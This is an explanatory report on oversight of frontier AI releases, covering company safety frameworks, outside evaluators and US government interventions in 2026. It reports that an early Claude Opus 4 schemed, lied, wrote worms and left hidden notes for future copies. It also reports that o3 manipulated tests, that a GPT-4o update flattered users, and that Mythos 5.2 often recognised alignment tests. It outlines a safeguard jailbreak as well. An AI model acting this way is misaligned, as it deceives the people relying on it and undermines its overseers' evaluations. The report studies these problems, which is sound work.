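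Instead of the old rule, the policy relies more on risk reports, which Anthropic committed to publishing every three to six months. Each report explains what Anthropic's models can do, how they could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Outside reviewers such as METR examine some of the reports. A report can make a bad decision harder to defend, but publishing one does not by itself prevent a model's release.

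### When a rival releases first

An explicit clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and lack of comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information supporting its claim that they are.

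If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, refusing to give the same help prevents fewer attacks. But increases in risk that look negligible one at a time can add up, and staying slightly safer than the worst competitor does not prevent this. Suppose five developers relax their safeguards in turn, and each adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster. Each can call its own contribution small, but together they have added a full percentage point.

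Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's release decisions without the clause. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to announce anything when this happens. A model could therefore pass because other models have raised the baseline risk, even though the written requirements have not changed.

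Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also have safety frameworks. The table compares the versions they published in 2025.

| Company | Who decides, and on what advice | Stated condition for holding a model back | What can loosen the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body, on the basis of a safety case | No general release of a model with a critical capability until that body accepts the safety case | Adoption of the rules may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
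| Meta | A leadership team, after review by research and product teams | No release at high risk; development stops at critical risk | Only catastrophes that the model would uniquely enable count |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates, on an internal risk assessment | Development and release pause if Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | The assessment compares the model with tools already available |
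| xAI | No named decider; "risk owners" look after particular risks | Safeguards count as adequate only if test scores stay within set limits | Expected benefits may outweigh a failed test |

Google DeepMind's clause is the broadest because it makes the company's adoption of its own rules depend on what others do. Meta's and Microsoft's definitions have a similar effect. Once a rival has released a model with a dangerous capability, a new model with the same capability no longer "uniquely" enables anything and adds less to what is already available.

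All six companies discussed here had promised something firmer. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they were among 16 AI developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress, said it remained committed to these promises, and pointed to its Preparedness Framework as its way of managing frontier risk.

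The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose rival has already released a more dangerous model. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and it can define them by the risk its model adds to what is already on the market. It can then keep its commitment while the total risk grows. Anthropic's revised policy is harder to reconcile with the commitment. A developer that finds an intolerable risk and continues because it is not in the lead breaks the commitment, unless it also revises what it counts as intolerable. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them mainly risks its reputation.

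### How much the text binds the company

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to release even systems with very dangerous capabilities. They used affordance theory, which examines what an object or a rule makes easy or hard for people to do, to identify which actions the framework demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows. They also compared the risks it covers with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of possible harms from AI, and found that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of these risks.

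The second finding matters more, and the framework's wording supports it. Although a model rated High "must" have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, the advisory group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive can accept whatever risk remains. Narrow coverage is less of a fault, since OpenAI wrote the framework for severe harms and deals with others elsewhere. For example, it moved political persuasion to its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour.

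A study of OpenAI's framework cannot establish how the company behaves. The framework would have allowed leadership to accept the risks of GPT-6.1 Astra, but leadership shelved the model. A company can also take too few precautions where its rules lack detail. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Coggins and colleagues are therefore best read as describing the minimum OpenAI has committed to do. That minimum matters most in a commercial emergency, when leadership is most likely to use its discretion.

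### Two launches that internal review did not stop

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, praised bad ideas, and encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI, the update had done well on standard tests, and a trial had suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery to weigh against the good results, and it launched the update. It withdrew the update within days.

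The Preparedness Framework would probably not have helped, because flattery is not among the capabilities it tracks and it covers small updates mainly when they make a model unexpectedly more capable. The testers were also in a weak position because they had only an impression to set against the data of those who favoured launching. OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative. Executives still decide how much weight to give testers' concerns. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch.

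The other case began in late 2022, when Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, tested a version of its Bing search engine on users in India. The version used GPT-4, which was not yet public. Microsoft had not obtained approval from the two companies' joint deployment safety board, which was set up to review major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 but later confirmed it. Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it learned of the tests.

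This board had more formal power than the Safety Advisory Group, since major releases were supposed to wait for its approval. But Microsoft already had the model and could release it to users without asking anyone. The board could have enforced its rule only if OpenAI had kept some technical control, for example by running the model on servers that blocked public access until the board approved the release.

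## What can outside evaluators change before a release?

Outside evaluators have even less control over a model than the joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft had. They see the model when the developer lets them, on terms the developer has agreed to, and often shortly before launch. Even so, one evaluator advised a developer not to deploy the version it had tested, and the developer published the advice.

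### The weeks before a launch

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave several organisations early checkpoints and some of its own test results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what they looked for, including the ability to work alone on long tasks, skill at hacking, and scheming (covertly working against the developer). Those testing for biological and hacking risks got the model both with and without its safeguards. Some testers could also read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They used it to look for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

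Evaluators specialise. METR mainly measures what models can do, such as how long a software task they can complete on their own. Apollo Research studies deception by putting AI models in invented situations where deceiving people would help them reach a goal. Its July 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, listed in Apollo's *Scheming research*, covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with its earlier checkpoints. The UK's AI Security Institute spends much of its time attacking safeguards.

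The evaluator then reports to the developer. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, six days before the launch. METR removed some material from the version it published, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. METR's Lucas Sato listed the cuts in an online comment and wrote that none affected the conclusions.

OpenAI usually summarises outside findings in the system card, the document about tests and safeguards that it publishes with a model. The excerpts it has published from its contracts with testers cover confidentiality and publication, but they don't require OpenAI to follow a recommendation or to postpone a launch until the testers have finished.

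Testers can run out of time. In April 2025 METR complained that it had relatively little time to test two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. It expected that more effort would have drawn better performance out of them, so its scores probably understated what the models could do. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR also noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. METR added that testing capabilities before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", so more time would have solved only part of the problem.

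### The advice against Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described the results in the system card it published with the model that May. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, then gave it a chance to achieve that goal by deceit. The early version schemed much more often than previous models had, and took more initiative. It sometimes repeated its lies when questioned. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents, or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, either publicly or internally.

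Anthropic had already seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It thought most of Apollo's findings arose because the early version obeyed harmful instructions far too readily in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users talk to it. This was partly because Anthropic had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent it. Anthropic also pointed out that none of Apollo's scenarios had told the model to avoid deception or harm.

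Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version on May 22, 2025. It said that many of the behaviours Apollo had reported no longer occurred in similar situations, or occurred much less often, but it had not formally tested the new version on Apollo's scenarios. It concluded from its own tests and its work with other outside evaluators that the final model's deceptive behaviour was still potentially concerning but broadly in line with that of models already on the market.

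The case shows that an evaluator can give a developer very unwelcome advice before a launch, and that the developer may publish it. Anthropic never released the version Apollo objected to to the public, but it is much harder to show that Apollo's advice was the reason. Anthropic had found the fault itself, and developers routinely replace early versions, so Anthropic might well have made the same repairs without asking Apollo. The case also did not test what happens when an evaluator objects to the final version a few days before an announced launch, when following the advice would be expensive.

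A second round of tests by Apollo could have shown whether the new training had worked on the scenarios that exposed the problem and, with fresh scenarios, whether the improvement extended beyond them. But Apollo could only advise, so it could not make a second round a condition of release.

### Findings that led to changes

The repairs to ChatGPT Agent show more clearly that an outside finding can change a safeguard, because OpenAI had not known about the flaws that CAISI reported. A more recent example is a 2026 outside review that found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. The company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

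Reviewers can also change the tests that a release decision depends on. While preparing the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain it to reach the High threshold for biological or cyber risk. Since few outside groups had the resources to repeat such an experiment, OpenAI retrained the model itself, had outside experts review the method over several weeks, and changed the final procedure in response. No safeguard changed, but the test matters more than usual for a model that the developer cannot recall. OpenAI also recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others. If developers did this regularly, outsiders could begin to estimate how often developers follow advice.

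### What an evaluator may publish

According to the 2025 contract excerpts, testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, and anything they learned from an unreleased model was confidential. Unless OpenAI agreed, a tester who thought a launch would be dangerous therefore could not warn the public beforehand, or use publicity to influence the decision while it was still open.

The terms changed after the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, is broader than OpenAI's programme. Six METR staff have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR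 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions that deprive readers of important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out three weeks after the announcement, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR has the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not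 discuss. Much of the missing evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation even though they might have reached a different one.

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The rest of the terms vary:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | What it may publish | Particular limits |
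|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI in training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, including what it could not assess | Staff statements need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Its assessment | Covers one training run at first |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
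| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings as the work proceeds | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI may not remove a finding from Apollo Research's reports just because it is unfavourable, but it can remove the supporting evidence. Apollo may then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this a right to "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo can also disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm what an employee told Apollo. These rights make it harder for OpenAI to hide that it is withholding something, but readers still do not learn what it withheld.

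Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has been the most open about the limits of its access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Its staff, who need OpenAI's approval, get six weeks of access from early December to a handful of models, transcripts from earlier training and tests, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can ask for more and will publicly report what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot.

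Transluce is barred from publishing results about internal-only models, and every model is internal-only until its release, so it can tell the public about a model only after the decision to release it. But it will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release and otherwise relies mainly on executives for information. Reporting to the committee could prove more valuable than publishing the findings, but only if the committee acts on them, and the public might never know if it didn't.

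Critics consider the programme much weaker than the one OpenAI promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement would discourage anyone who wanted to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI let them in voluntarily, but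 objected that Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

Delays in publishing findings matter most close to a launch. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This protects users when the problem is a security flaw, since publishing early would help attackers. But if assessors find evidence that a model deceives people, the delay could keep it from the public until after the release.

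Like METR and Apollo, the UK's AI Security Institute depends on developers' agreement for access and does not certify models as safe. But because it is part of a government, it can take a worrying result to ministers even when it cannot publish it. It may still hesitate to do so, since a developer that felt betrayed could share less next time. METR and Apollo have no comparable audience, so their publication rights are more important to them.

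### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports illustrate how much access improves criticism. For the 2025 pilot report, METR saw the full text and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. For its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in March 2026, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

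In its May 2026 review, METR found the evidence on automated research inadequate, citing faults in the staff survey and a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had argued that its models were not about to automate research completely. METR objected that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before it automated all of the work.

By November, METR had much deeper access and was measuring that acceleration itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. This assessment became public almost four months after July 15, which is late for an early warning. An evaluator working inside the company could have raised the possibility in July,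 although Anthropic would still have decided whether to act on it.

### When models recognise tests

Even when evaluators have better access, a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

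A calculation illustrates how much a model's ability to recognise tests could weaken a clean result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is disloyal, and that a test exposes a disloyal model 90% of the time if the model does not recognise it. A loyal model always passes. After a clean result, the chance that the model is disloyal falls to about 1.1%. Now suppose that a disloyal model recognises the test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. The test then exposes it only 3.6% of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance of disloyalty from 10% to about 9.7%.

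The tests that a model fails to recognise are probably the most ordinary ones, in which it has the least to gain from misbehaving. The dramatic scenarios, with secret plans and unguarded passwords, matter most but are easier to recognise. Adding more tests would therefore probably help less than if recognition were a matter of luck. If it were, a hundred independent tests would catch the disloyal model more than 97% of the time, because it would fail to recognise about four of them.

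The 96% figure does not establish that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when nobody is testing it. A model can consider that something might be a test without believing it, and can suspect a test yet behave as it would have anyway. It might also suspect tests during ordinary use and behave well there for the same reason. The danger is that it behaves differently in tests and in real use, and a test alone cannot measure that difference. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a related doubt about the alignment benchmark results that companies report, because it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

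Evaluators accept much of this, and it is one reason they want to work inside companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three weaknesses of examining only the final version: models can be aware that they are being tested, severe harm can occur during internal use, and much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, which no test of the model can reveal. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

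Tests can still prove that something is wrong. The early version of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo tested failed whether or not it suspected a test, and CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked regardless of what the model believed. Evaluators can also study the effect of suspicion directly. Apollo and OpenAI have jointly shown that awareness of being tested or overseen changes how models behave. In its current pilot, Apollo is combining tests with records of training and internal use, where a model has less reason to think the situation is staged. It is also checking whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its developers. If it would not, records of internal use that show no problems are also weak evidence.

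Tests of ability can also reassure evaluators, because a model that cannot do something dangerous is safe in that respect whatever it intends. In May, METR accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields. This argument fails if a model hides what it can do, and it gets weaker as models improve. METR's doubts about the July models suggest that the argument may soon stop working for AI research.

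## What power do US authorities have over releases?

No US law gives a federal agency the power to approve or refuse the release of an AI model. But in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and got OpenAI to postpone a general release. Both happened within four weeks of an executive order that describes government testing as voluntary.

### Testing by agreement

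CAISI tests models that developers voluntarily make available. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered it models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have since done the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The first two agreements, signed with CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, promised access to major new models before and after release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and did not cover every frontier developer.

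A developer that dislikes CAISI's findings can still release its model. But CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which also administers export controls, so a developer that ignores CAISI may later have to deal with the officials who enforce those controls.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 told several agencies to design a testing scheme within 60 days. It has four parts:

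1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
2. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies.
3. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
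4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, not necessarily before a public one. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order never defines a trusted partner or limits how long the early access may last. The government and a developer could therefore agree to restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely.

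The order does not set a standard that a model must pass or require a developer to fix what the testers find. If the government has reached no conclusion after 30 days, the order does not prevent the developer from releasing the model. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find the risks.

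Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), took this as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves new medicines. It also thought the benchmark would provide the measurements a later mandatory scheme would need.

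The disclaimer limits only what section 3 of the order authorises. Section 5 preserves any power that an agency holds under other laws, and the Commerce Department used such a power ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who would use it to defend computer systems. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

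Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both Sacks's account and Anthropic's.

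At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration.

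Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and its tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had reported, not everything their technique might have produced. But the company named the models it had compared, so others could check. Commerce's letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic had received only spoken evidence when it made its statement.

The models came back in stages. On June 26 Commerce allowed Mythos 5 to return to selected users. These were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted while Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

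Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, even though a weakness in them had led Commerce to act.

The government would also get earlier access to models and their safeguards, help from Anthropic staff with the tests, computing power for research, and warnings about serious jailbreaks, according to the same announcement. Some of this extended existing work, but after 18 days of export controls the government had a repaired flaw and better access. CAISI had got the flaws in ChatGPT Agent fixed without such pressure, because OpenAI agreed that they were serious. Coercion may be the only way to get a repair that a developer considers unnecessary, but a government can also use it when the developer is right.

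### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

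OpenAI complied reluctantly on June 26. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. OpenAI had accepted the preview as the best route to a wider release within weeks.

CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) said the administration had given a "green light". A White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

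### Is this licensing in effect?

Critics on both left and right think the US now has a licensing system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the centre-left Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concludes that the order amounts to licensing, and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to qualify.

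A threat to force a model's withdrawal can work like a veto even if the government probably would not carry it out. Suppose a developer would lose 10 units of value by waiting two weeks, and 60 by launching now and then having to withdraw the model. It will wait if it thinks the chance of a forced withdrawal is above one in six. If a court ruling lowered its estimate to one in ten, it would launch.

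The evidence that this happened to OpenAI is suggestive but incomplete. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order cannot explain all of its cooperation. But OpenAI also delayed a launch it was ready to make and described the delay as a way to reach general availability sooner, which makes sense only if it expected officials to obstruct a broader launch.

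Officials also used the language of approval. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. The White House's denial in July relied on the June 2 order, which the official presented as barring mandatory licensing, although its text states only that section 3 does not authorise it.

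"Licensing" is a fair description of the launch of GPT-5.6, but it fits the overall arrangement less well. A licensing system requires developers to apply before they release anything. Anthropic released Fable 5 without applying, and the government acted three days later. A model that officials did not notice or did not consider dangerous could still come out without review.

Unlike the government's review of Fable 5, a licence would also give developers some protection. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, objected that the government had "reviewed and cleared" the model before disabling it. "Cleared" is too strong, because there was no formal clearance, and Anthropic could therefore take part in testing without ever learning whether it had passed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because the government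 acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

The government may still have been right to worry about Fable 5. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. An article in War on the Rocks argues that even a sound technical case needs a standard process for weighing the evidence and choosing a proportionate remedy. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided Congress creates it and the process is transparent.

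### The doubts about export law

The strength of the threat depends on whether Commerce had the authority to carry it out. It used an "is informed" letter, by which it can require a particular company to get a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, considered its legal basis plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, is more sceptical.

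The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but Commerce applied it to all foreign nationals and did not say which military uses it meant.

The larger problem is that using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Someone who downloads a model's weights receives the technology, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce has previously classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that being able to access technology does not by itself count as a release.

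Commerce could reply that a model's answers can leak the technology. In distillation, a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained of foreign companies doing this. The essay counters that the rules on deemed exports exclude the version of ordinary software that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

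Rozenshtein discusses another theory, that some individual answers are controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to develop tools for a cyberattack. This is a better argument for blocking dangerous answers than for banning all use by foreigners. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if existing law clearly covered such access.

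On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, challenged the directive in court. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left much less for a judge to decide. When the government stops using a power before a court rules on whether it exists, the power may remain useful as a threat for a long time.

Export law is also a poor substitute for a general power over releases. It stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Any broader scheme would raise constitutional questions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether model weights are speech, but recommends that any system for licensing them include free-speech protections.

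### The unpublished framework

The administration completed the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had read them, or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it restricted developers from sharing models with other governments, two of the questions raised in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

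Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train models to score below the threshold, and attackers would learn which capabilities officials fear most. These risks don't justify concealing who makes a decision, how long it may take, or how a developer can contest it.

Secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big developers had read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published. Small developers cannot prepare for requirements that only their competitors have seen. According to Just Security, the choice of trusted partners will probably create a similar advantage, since companies with good government contacts are likelier to get early access.

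Conservative and progressive critics warn of similar political misuse. The James Madison Institute worries that officials could delay a model's release and ask why its answers disagree with federal policy. The Center for American Progress imagines one political party getting early access to a powerful model before an election while the other waits. Both abuses are hypothetical, but outsiders would have trouble detecting them while the rules and the list of partners are secret.

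The events of June are consistent with retaliation against Anthropic, but also with a government that asks first and coerces those who refuse, so they do not prove favouritism. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose them on comparable models. But the administration also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute, to restrict a model of similar ability. OpenAI agreed before launching, whereas Anthropic had already launched and reportedly refused to withdraw its model. Published criteria would make it possible to distinguish the two explanations.

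### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It applies most heavily to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

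SB 53 gives state officials no power to refuse a release. They might not hear about one beforehand, since a developer can wait until launch day to publish its report on a new model. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer.

SB 53 does, however, make it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework. This turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, but the company decides how strict those duties are. Releasing a model above a certain level of risk would be a violation if the framework ruled it out without exception, but a dangerous release can comply with a framework that lets the chief executive accept the risk, as OpenAI's does.

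New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and now resembles California's law. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has its own measure on frontier developers, SB 315.

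California and New York both came close to enacting stronger laws. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could have sought a court order to stop a violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it targeted the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

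The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar prohibition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Those amendments removed the prohibition from the law that will take effect.

Neither prohibition would have required developers to get a permit. The developer would still have judged the risk first, and an official who disagreed would have had to learn of the release in time and persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable, which is hard when experts disagree about the probability of a disaster. But a developer that knew the risk was unreasonable would have broken the law by releasing the model. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act makes such a release illegal in itself.

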